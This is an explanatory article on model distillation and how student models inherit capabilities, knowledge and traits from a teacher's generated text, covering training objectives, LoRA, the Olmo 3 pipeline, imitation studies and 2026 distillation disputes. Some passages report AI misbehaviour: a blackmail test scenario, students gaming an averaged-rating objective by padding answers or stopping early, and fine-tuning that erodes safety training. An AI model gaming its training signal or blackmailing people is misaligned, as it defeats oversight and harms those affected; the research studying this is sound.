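# How AI models pass behavioral traits to other models through the training data they generate

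## Training a model on another model's outputs

Developers of large language models often train a new model, the student, on text written by an existing model, the teacher. Students gain skills this way, such as solving equations or writing code. They can also pick up the teacher's tone, preferences, biases and values, including some that no developer meant to pass on. Researchers call these behavioral tendencies traits, and much of the research on how training data carries them dates from 2025 and 2026. This research covers plain imitation, as when a student trained on flattering answers starts to flatter, and subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data whose content is unrelated to it.

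### From base model to assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, usually billions of numbers, which training adjusts.

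The first and longest stage is pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and at each position adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result, called a base model, continues text competently but has no settled way of responding to a user. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

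Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, is a good example because its developers published the training data and code along with the weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then trained them on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by 50 or 100 billion more that included long documents.

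Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers assemble prompts paired with answers and train the model to assign a higher probability to each answer token, given the prompt and the answer so far. This works the same way as pretraining but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before it answers, SFT used 45.4 billion tokens, less than one percent of the pretraining total. SFT may still shape much of a model's behavior. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models to pretraining and SFT combined, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning (training by reward). The team had not expected this result and cautioned against extending it to other model families.

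People wrote the SFT answers for the early chat models. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this has largely ended because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Models are also cheaper. Having a person judge which of two answers is better costs a dollar or more, compared with less than a cent for a model, and writing a full answer presumably takes a person longer. Recent datasets are also too large for a developer to plausibly hire people to write them. Alpaca, a widely used dataset from 2023, has 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts3, from 2025, has 1.2 million examples and about 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from roughly 190 tokens to over 8,000, largely because the newer examples contain reasoning traces, the long working-out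 that a reasoning model writes before its final answer.

### Two training objectives

Training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. The term now includes SFT on a teacher's text, but it originally meant training on the teacher's output probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large network, or the average of several, into one small enough to run with less compute. They noticed that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are also informative. A network that labels a photograph "BMW" also gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and those ratios reflect how the network generalizes. So they trained the small network on all the probabilities, which they called "soft targets", after raising a temperature setting that flattens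 the distribution and makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training.

On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match a large network's soft targets, compared with 67 for the large network itself. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one output bias, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

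For language models the same idea applies token by token. Let c_t stand for the prompt plus the answer up to position t, y_t for the token the teacher wrote there, q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. SFT on the teacher's text minimizes the cross-entropy on the written tokens:

−Σ_t log p(y_t | c_t)

Matching the teacher's full output probabilities minimizes

−Σ_t Σ_k q(k | c_t) log p(k | c_t)

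where k runs over the whole vocabulary. This second quantity equals the teacher's own entropy, which training the student cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, a measure of the gap between two distributions that reaches zero only when they are identical.

A short example, with invented numbers, makes the difference concrete. A prompt asks for a good pet for a small flat, and the teacher writes "A cat.", which is three tokens counting the full stop. The student currently gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. Its SFT loss is −ln(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7), or about 1.27, and the loss would fall to zero if the student gave each token a probability of 1. The teacher itself had no such certainty. At the second position it gave "cat" only 0.6, with the rest on two other animals:

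| Next token after "A" | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from SFT | Push from full matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| hamster | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The last two columns follow from the gradient that Hinton and colleagues derive. Training changes each token's score according to the target probability minus the student's probability. For SFT, the target is 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other token, so training lowers the score for "hamster". Full matching raises it, because the teacher assigns "hamster" a higher probability than the student does. The same comparison applies to the first and third tokens.

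The disagreement shrinks as the teacher answers the prompt more times. If it answered a thousand times and every answer began with "A", about 600 would continue with "cat", 300 with "hamster" and 100 with "dog", and the SFT pushes would average out to those in the right-hand column. Written answers therefore also carry the teacher's probabilities, but with more noise.

The choice between full matching and SFT often depends on a developer's access to the teacher. Full matching requires the teacher's probabilities, whereas SFT works with any model whose text the developer can obtain, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Matching per token also often requires both models to split text into tokens the same way. DeepSeek used plain SFT on text from its reasoning model R1 to make a set of smaller Qwen and Llama students.

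A student trained only on a teacher's text is not trained to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss at each position as the KL divergence between the two models' distributions, computed on the text the student has just written. Hugging Face lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models trained this way. Their teachers are usually no larger than the student, because they are copies of the same base model, each with extra training in one domain.

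### Changing all of the weights or a few

Any of these objectives can adjust every weight in the student, which is full fine-tuning, or only a small added set. The usual way to do the latter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make very large models cheaper to adapt. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W0. LoRA freezes W0 and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W0. In the form that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, use, the layer's new weights are

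W = W0 + (α/r)BA

B has as many rows as W0 but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W0. The developer sets the constant α, which scales the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the update can use to shift the layer's output. At rank 1, the update adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and A determines the multiple for each input. At rank 8, it adds a mixture of eight fixed vectors. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the size in GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million numbers and a rank-8 update has 196,608. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice for adapting GPT-3. At rank 4, with LoRA on only some of the matrices, the file that stores a fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Raising the rank toward the full size of the matrix roughly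 recovers full fine-tuning.

LoRA makes training more efficient but restricts what it can change. The original subliminal-learning experiments on open-weight students used LoRA at rank 8, so their results might not hold at a different rank or with full fine-tuning.

### The steps of a synthetic-data pipeline

Fine-tuning on generated answers starts with collecting prompts. Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.27 million examples for the smaller Olmo 3 Think, mostly from public collections. About 860,000 are mathematics and about 670,000 are code. The rest include about 90,000 on safety, 290 on Olmo's own identity, and 83,054 from WildChat, a collection of real users' chatbot conversations. Many prompts are counted more than once because they appear with several different answers.

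Olmo 3 Think has two main teachers. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote most of the answers for mathematics, code and prompts with exact, checkable instructions. DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers on chat and safety, along with some multilingual and table-handling ones. Much of the mathematics came from an existing dataset, OpenThoughts3. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the steps of the data pipeline, run while building that dataset. In those experiments, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scores higher on the target benchmarks.

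Generating answers mainly requires computing time. The Olmo team kept existing answers that were complete and used QwQ-32B to regenerate the incomplete ones, allowing up to 32,000 tokens each. For one large set of Python problems, the team generated up to 16 answers per prompt.

The team then filtered the answers, running code against test cases that GPT-4.1 had written and using small programs to check whether answers followed their instructions. It also filtered for signs of the teacher model, removing answers that mentioned other model developers or date cutoffs, repeated themselves excessively, or contained reasoning that had too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". These filters targeted only traits that somebody had already thought to look for. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers and found that none significantly improved performance,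 but they measured mathematics, code and science scores, so their result doesn't show how filtering affects traits.

Before the full run, the Olmo team trained trial models on a base set of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Adding one set of precise-instruction prompts raised the score on an instruction-following test from 35.7 to 70.4. The team also deleted examples that overlapped with test questions. It then trained for two passes over the data at several learning rates. For the larger model, it averaged the weights of two runs.

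The developers evaluated candidate models on benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge, chat and safety. They also asked each candidate a set of qualitative questions, which they call "vibe tests", and used the results to pick the final version.

Text from other models also enters Olmo 3 later in training. After SFT, the team trained Think on pairs of answers, a better one from Qwen3 32B and a worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Plain SFT on the Qwen3 32B answers had made the model worse. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without long reasoning, starts from the Think model after SFT. It is then trained on data that includes answers from GPT-4.1, followed by a similar round of paired training. Anyone auditing Instruct for inherited traits has at least five models to consider as sources.

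### Capabilities, facts and traits

A capability is a task a model can do, such as solving a competition problem, and evaluators measure it by the share of correct results. A fact is a piece of information the model can reproduce, and question-answering tests measure it in much the same way. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the smaller Olmo trails the Qwen 3 models on knowledge mainly because the Qwen 3 models learned from Qwen's largest model, but they did not test this.

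A trait is what a model tends to do when it is able to respond in several ways. Often there is no correct answer, so evaluators measure how often or how strongly the behavior appears. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which compares Gemini and Olmo training data, uses both measures. For one trait, the team asked models to summarize 800 documents dated 2026 and counted the responses that doubted the date. For another, they repeatedly told a model that it was wrong and had a second model rate the negative emotion in the replies from 0 to 10.

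Behavioral traits overlap somewhat with knowledge and capabilities. A model that doubts the date may lack a fact as well as tend to be suspicious. A trait can also depend on a capability. Olmo didn't blackmail anyone in a contrived test scenario, but Google DeepMind thinks this probably reflects limited ability, so a low score on that test is weak evidence of good values.

Most of the automatic checks in the Olmo pipeline concern capability, so a correct solution passes them whether its tone is modest or boastful. SFT then trains the model to predict every token of that solution, including any boasts.

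## Estimating what a student can gain from a stronger model

Developers who train a student on a stronger model's text usually want it to gain that model's abilities, but a student can appear to have gained them when it only sounds like its teacher. The real gain depends on the student's base model, what the training text covers, and whether the teacher is ahead in style, skill or knowledge. Estimates of this gain have changed a lot since 2023, when an influential study concluded that imitation taught little beyond style.

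### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models, often Meta's LLaMA, on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, estimated that it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own series of imitation models.

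"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. For broad imitation, the training data came from text that people had already posted or released: about 50,000 cleaned dialogues from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. About 70 crowdworkers then compared students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

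Benchmark scores pointed the other way. On tests of exam-style knowledge, short factual questions and coding, broad imitation left accuracy flat or lowered it, however much ChatGPT text the researchers added. The scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, also show what happened when the training data resembled the test:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
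|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT dialogues | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the test's style | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the small targeted set closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. To make that set, the researchers repeatedly showed ChatGPT five sample questions with answers and asked for similar ones.

Some of this movement, in both directions, may come from answer format. The benchmark counts only exact matches with a short answer, so a student that has learned to chat can lose points on facts it still retains, while one that has learned to give three-word replies can gain points. Six thousand generated questions could hardly have covered the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues favor the view that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it acquired in pretraining.

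The raters went wrong because the students had copied the cues that people use when they can't check an answer. After training on 150 million tokens, a student used a list in 81 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13 percent for plain LLaMA. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt used a list in 83 percent of those cases, so the student had almost nothing left to learn on that measure. The correlation between the student's answer lengths and ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 to 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the second ChatGPT answer. GPT-4 judged 98 percent of the student's answers authoritative in tone, the same share as ChatGPT's.

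In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The student's answer is structured like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but it is completely wrong. A crowdworker would have to know the subject or spend a long time researching it to notice the errors. The researchers also removed coding prompts from the comparison because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably, even though wrong answers are often easiest to expose in code.

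Both the ratings and the benchmark scores rose with the size of the base model, whereas adding more ChatGPT text did not help. The researchers' explanation was that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data could not make up the difference. They also repeated a warning from earlier work that training a student to state facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess. They advised open-model developers to build better base models rather than collect more imitation data, though they had tried only simple ways of collecting it and only SFT. They noted that using the stronger model as a source of rewards might work better.

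### Training small models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 together with its small Qwen and Llama students. It had trained the students on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own worked solutions, and used no reinforcement learning on them. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives these scores, as percentages correct on a single attempt:

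| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

A 7-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o by 46 points on competition mathematics, where answers must be exact and a confident tone does not raise the score. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation fails to improve problem solving.

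Several things had changed since 2023. R1's text included its reasoning as well as its answers, so the students could imitate a method, including how to check work and start over. DeepSeek kept only reasoning that led to correct answers. Most of the data concerned mathematics, code and science, so the training was closer to the targeted imitation that had worked on Natural Questions than to the broad imitation that had failed. The base models were also much better. The two smallest students began as Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics.

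The 2023 finding about base models therefore still holds, and the scores in the table rise with student size. The advice against investing in imitation data has held up less well. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, far below the 72.6 percent of the student trained only to copy R1. Better data brought further gains: the OpenThoughts project, whose pipeline experiments the previous section described, trained a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 53 percent on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's student of the same size.

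The table gives little information about knowledge. Of its benchmarks, GPQA Diamond depends most on knowledge, and the smallest student scored 33.8 percent on its four-option questions, where guessing would average 25 percent. The same student solved 84 percent of MATH-500. This could mean that it learned to reason but still lacked the scientific knowledge, though GPQA questions also require reasoning, so weak reasoning could also explain the low score.

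### Skills and facts in on-policy distillation

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated skills from knowledge by building a small artificial world. A "fact" is a table that assigns a random digit to each pair of digits, so a model can know the entries only by having seen them. The "skill" is doing a calculation in the right order. Some calculations are chains, in which each step uses the previous result. Others branch, so the model must work out two parts separately, keep both results and then combine them.

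The starting student knew 20 tables and could do chained calculations. One teacher, a copy of the student with extra training, knew five more tables. Another teacher had learned branching calculations but no new tables. Tang and Yang then ran on-policy distillation, which trains a student on text it generates itself, with four students of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

On the training prompts, the students' own attempts eventually matched the exact answer more than 95 percent of the time when the task needed only the new skill, but stayed at or below about 30 percent when it needed the unknown tables. On new test questions, students of the skilled teacher averaged 79 percent on branching patterns they had not seen in distillation, compared with under 1 percent for a control group whose teacher was an unchanged copy of the student. Students of the knowledgeable teacher averaged 13 percent on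 single lookups in the new tables and 0.5 percent on chains of lookups. They laid out each calculation correctly but filled in the wrong digits.

The cause lies mostly in the loss. On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse KL divergence,

D = Σ_k p(k | c_t) log [ p(k | c_t) / q(k | c_t) ]

where p is the student's distribution and q the teacher's, as before. The forward version, which the previous section described, weights each token by the teacher's probability. The reverse version weights it by the student's. The push on the score of token k is then q_k − p_k for forward KL, and p_k × [log(q_k / p_k) + D] for reverse KL. An invented case shows the difference. The student is almost certain of a wrong digit, and the teacher knows the right one:

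| Next digit | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct digit | 0.91 | 0.001 | +0.909 | +0.011 |
| The student's wrong digit | 0.01 | 0.991 | −0.981 | −0.066 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.01 | 0.001 | +0.009 | +0.007 |

Reverse KL pushes the correct digit up about one-eightieth as hard as forward KL does, and barely favors it over the eight remaining wrong digits. If the student had been undecided, with a probability of 0.1 on every digit, reverse KL would have pushed the correct digit up about half as hard as forward KL (0.41 versus 0.81). By this arithmetic, reverse KL is weakest where a student is confidently wrong.

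When Tang and Yang changed only the loss, from reverse KL to forward KL, accuracy on single lookups rose from 11 to 54 percent in one model and from 33 to 94 percent in another. The results were nearly the same whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. So the limit in the paper's title applies to the usual reverse-KL method, and a developer who wants to pass on facts can use forward KL instead. Training on the student's own text did make correct multi-step solutions more probable under either loss.

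Their check on natural language is less decisive. They fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026, and it then answered 85 percent of them correctly. A 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy went from 11 to 10 percent after distillation on the same questions. With a mathematics teacher, the student's score on 201 new competition problems rose from 17.4 to 23.9 percent, a gain of 13 problems. But the student also gained 4 problems after distillation from the recent-events teacher, which was worse at mathematics than the student. Some of the improvement may therefore be noise or an effect of the training procedure itself.

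### Teachers that fail, and stronger teachers that teach worse

If on-policy distillation passes on a way of working rather than a stock of answers, the teacher might not need to solve the training problems at all. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested this with two sets of 7,000 mathematics problems. In one set, both of the teachers under comparison had failed every problem, and in the other both had solved every one. Each student had one teacher from its own family with further reinforcement learning, and one larger teacher that its developers had trained by the same recipe as the student. The scores are averages over six competition benchmarks:

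| Student, with its score before distillation | Teacher | Trained on problems the teacher failed | Trained on problems the teacher solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 25.5 | JustRL-1.5B (extra reinforcement learning) | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 25.5 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (same recipe) | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 13.0 | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math (extra reinforcement learning) | 26.7 | 26.4 |
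| Qwen3-1.7B, 13.0 | Qwen3-8B (same recipe) | 14.2 | 13.2 |

One student doubled its score under a teacher that had failed every training problem, while a teacher twice as large that had solved them all added almost nothing. Each failure was a single wrong attempt, so the first teacher might have solved some of the problems on another try. A teacher that fails a problem can still help because, in on-policy distillation, it never writes a solution. It only rates the student's next step, which it can do well without being able to finish the problem.

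Yang and colleagues think the students learn where in a solution to be uncertain about the next token. At most positions the next token is nearly certain, but at a few, such as the start of a new approach, several continuations are plausible. In successful runs, the student's pattern of certainty and uncertainty moved toward the teacher's. In failed runs, the two patterns already matched closely at the start, which left little to learn. They also built artificial teachers by giving another teacher a good teacher's pattern but keeping the other teacher's own ranking of tokens, and students improved from that change alone.

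Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, report a sharper reversal. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base under four teachers. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2 percent on AIME 2025 throughout training. The best teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same kind of extra training.

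To explain this, the researchers compared the teacher's average preference for the student's correct solutions with its preference for the incorrect ones. For the strongest teacher the difference was negative, so it tended to give relatively more probability to the student's incorrect solutions, perhaps because it would never write the correct ones the way the student did. A developer can measure this difference on a sample of graded student answers before paying for a full run. The measure is an imperfect filter, though, because a single early check would have rejected the best teacher, whose difference also began negative and turned positive only later in training.

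A teacher's size and extra reinforcement learning aren't enough to predict the student's gain either. Yang and colleagues got their largest gain from a 4-billion-parameter teacher with extra reinforcement learning, the same general kind of model that failed in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different students and training details, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

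Wang and colleagues also found that the training objective can improve while the student gets worse. Their version of the method averages the teacher's ratings over the length of an answer. Some students diluted bad ratings by padding their answers until they hit the length limit, and others wrote a safe opening line and stopped. In both cases accuracy fell as the average rating rose, so a rising average is not evidence that the student has improved.

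### New ability or better use of old ability

A student may also have been able to solve the problems before distillation, but only rarely. Researchers check for this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Wang and colleagues ran up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The distilled students led clearly up to about 64 attempts, but the base model gradually caught up after that. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports a similar limit for small students. In all 27 combinations of training route, model size and benchmark, the distilled student solved a smaller share of problems in one attempt than the same student, before distillation, had solved at least once in many attempts.

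That standard is generous to the starting student, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model with a thousand attempts can reach some of them by luck or faulty reasoning. There is also contrary evidence. Tang and Yang's student models went from almost never completing a branching calculation to solving 88 percent of unseen ones within 32 attempts, and they cite a report from Alibaba's Qwen team in which on-policy distillation raised pass@64 on mathematics. The most likely interpretation is that distillation in mathematics mostly makes occasional successes reliable, because current base models have already seen so much mathematics, and that it can also build a skill that pretraining left out. In either case, a user who asks a question only once benefits from the greater reliability.

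### Disputes over copying closed models

In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of gaining abilities this way on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude models by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to these firms using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It described the methods but did not publish the records.

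DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than twice the number of examples in the 2023 imitation study. They could not by themselves explain a frontier model's abilities, but they could have helped with particular skills. According to Anthropic, some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers against a rubric, which would supply rewards for reinforcement learning. A student that learns from grades could in principle surpass its teacher, because it isn't copying the teacher's text. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools, are several times the 2.27 million examples that the Olmo team used for the smaller Olmo 3 Think.

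In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba, which it accused of extracting 28 million Claude responses, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, wrote that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from their newspaper, China's *Global Times*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based labs, including Xiaomi. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* puts Alibaba's total at 151 million queries.

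US officials had long attributed the rapid progress of Chinese AI to distillation. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked about having trained a frontier model in fifteen days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside specialists who called the charge political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian's dates are a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's text, but a weaker one against a late round of supervised fine-tuning on it, which takes a small fraction of the computing that pretraining does.

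NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) presents the fullest version of the case. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The three US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to unauthorized access through resellers and shared subscriptions, in breach of the American companies' terms.

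The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. Either the advisory's dates are wrong or some of the list applies to later DeepSeek models.

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own work (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that American firms also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

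The accusers claim that these firms collected text and that they depend on it. Traffic records can show the first. For the second, the agencies call distillation the core of the firms' strategy and cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale measures how much text a firm took, and the experiments above include several cases in which a student trained on a lot of text but gained little. Showing dependence would require comparing the same model trained with and without the text, which only the accused firms could do.

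The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to accounts they suspect, so such text bought from a reseller may include altered answers. A student trained on those answers might learn less than the teacher's public test scores suggest.

### What the lag of open-weight models can show

Both sides could cite how closely open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, follow closed ones. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo about six. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated the gap for cybersecurity alone.

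These figures show roughly how long a closed model stays ahead on the tested tasks before anyone can download a comparable one. They also rule out a strong reading of the 2023 paper, in which open models would stay far behind because they lacked good base models.

These comparisons can't show how the followers caught up. Published research, more computing power, better data, training aimed at the benchmarks and imitation would all shorten the lag. Only a very short lag would help distinguish imitation from the other causes, because a firm can't normally copy a model before it is available. Three months is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune on them, or to finish a model that was already in training. A composite score can also hide differences between skills, as when a student matches its teacher in mathematics but has much less factual knowledge.

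### Testing an imitation claim

Measuring what a student gained from its teacher requires running the starting model, the student and the teacher on every test. Without the starting model's scores, ability the student already had can be mistaken for a gain from the teacher. It also helps a great deal to test a control student, trained the same way but with an unchanged copy of the starting model as its teacher. Any improvement in the control comes from the training procedure rather than from a stronger teacher.

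| Claim | Test | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The student gained style | Compare length, layout and tone with the teacher's answers, using a second set of teacher answers as the upper limit | The student approaches that limit, and its advantage with raters disappears once experts grade correctness alone |
| The student gained skill | Set new problems with checkable answers, put every fact they need in the prompt, and vary the structure from that of the training problems | The student beats both the starting model and the control |
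| The student gained knowledge | Ask short questions, with no documents to consult, about facts that the starting model doesn't know, and accept any wording of the right answer | The student answers correctly, including on facts it met only in the teacher's training signal |

The most useful comparison is between the student's answers to the same hard questions with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. If the student fails without the facts but passes with them, it lacks knowledge. If it fails both ways while the teacher passes, it lacks the skill. Accepting any wording of a correct answer matters because a change of format alone can move a score by several points, as it may have done on Natural Questions in 2023.

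For a skill, the tester should then give the starting model many attempts at each problem and read some of its successes to discard lucky ones. If the starting model already solved most of the problems in at least some attempts, the teacher made an existing skill reliable. For knowledge, it helps to separate questions about facts that the teacher's text stated from questions about facts that it didn't. SFT can pass on the stated facts. A higher score on the other questions suggests that the student has become better at recalling what it learned in pretraining, or that the test questions leaked.

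An outsider who suspects a company of copying another model can run these tests on the company's finished model, but usually has no access to the model the company started from. Without that access, the outsider can measure how similar the finished model is to the suspected source in style, skill and knowledge, but has no sound way to tell how much of the similarity comes from imitation and how much from everything else the company did.

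## Identifying the traits that ordinary answers pass on

A teacher's ordinary answers have a typical length and vocabulary. They also reflect how readily the teacher refuses requests, and they sometimes have a political slant. A student can pick up all of this by imitation, as models trained on ChatGPT's answers did with its style in 2023. Researchers have since measured a much wider range of traits and found that students became more like the teacher in some and less like it in others.

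### Measuring passive inheritance

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) is an early broad survey. It uses the term "passive inheritance" for changes in a student that nobody selected the training data to produce. Two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, each answered the Alpaca prompts, which cover general topics. The researchers then used LoRA to train three students, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, on each set of answers.

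They measured length and reading difficulty on 100 new prompts. For toxicity, they gave each model 300 prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, sampled 25 completions per prompt and scored the worst. The results for the two students that learned from each other were:

| Student and teacher | Property | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, taught by Mixtral | Reading difficulty (Gunning-Fog index) | 12.9 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
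| | Average length in tokens | 197 | 148 | 330 |
| | Worst-case toxicity (0 to 100) | 71.7 | 65.2 | 77.2 |
| Mixtral, taught by Llama 2 7B | Reading difficulty (Gunning-Fog index) | 13.8 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| | Average length in tokens | 148 | 197 | 346 |
| | Worst-case toxicity (0 to 100) | 65.2 | 71.7 | 86.5 |

After training, the students' answers were almost exactly as difficult to read as the teacher's, but their length did not match. Mixtral wrote shorter answers than Llama, yet training on Mixtral's text made Llama's answers 68 percent longer. Students trained on their own answers stayed near their original length, so the source of the text clearly affected length, but the teacher's average length poorly predicted the student's.

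Toxicity rose above both the student's earlier level and the teacher's. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmless, useful text can undo some of a model's safety training. If so, much of this increase is a side effect of fine-tuning rather than a trait inherited from the teacher. Social bias also changed erratically. On one test of stereotypes about disability, Llama 2 13B's score rose from 7.7 to 13.9 after it learned from a teacher that scored 5.7.

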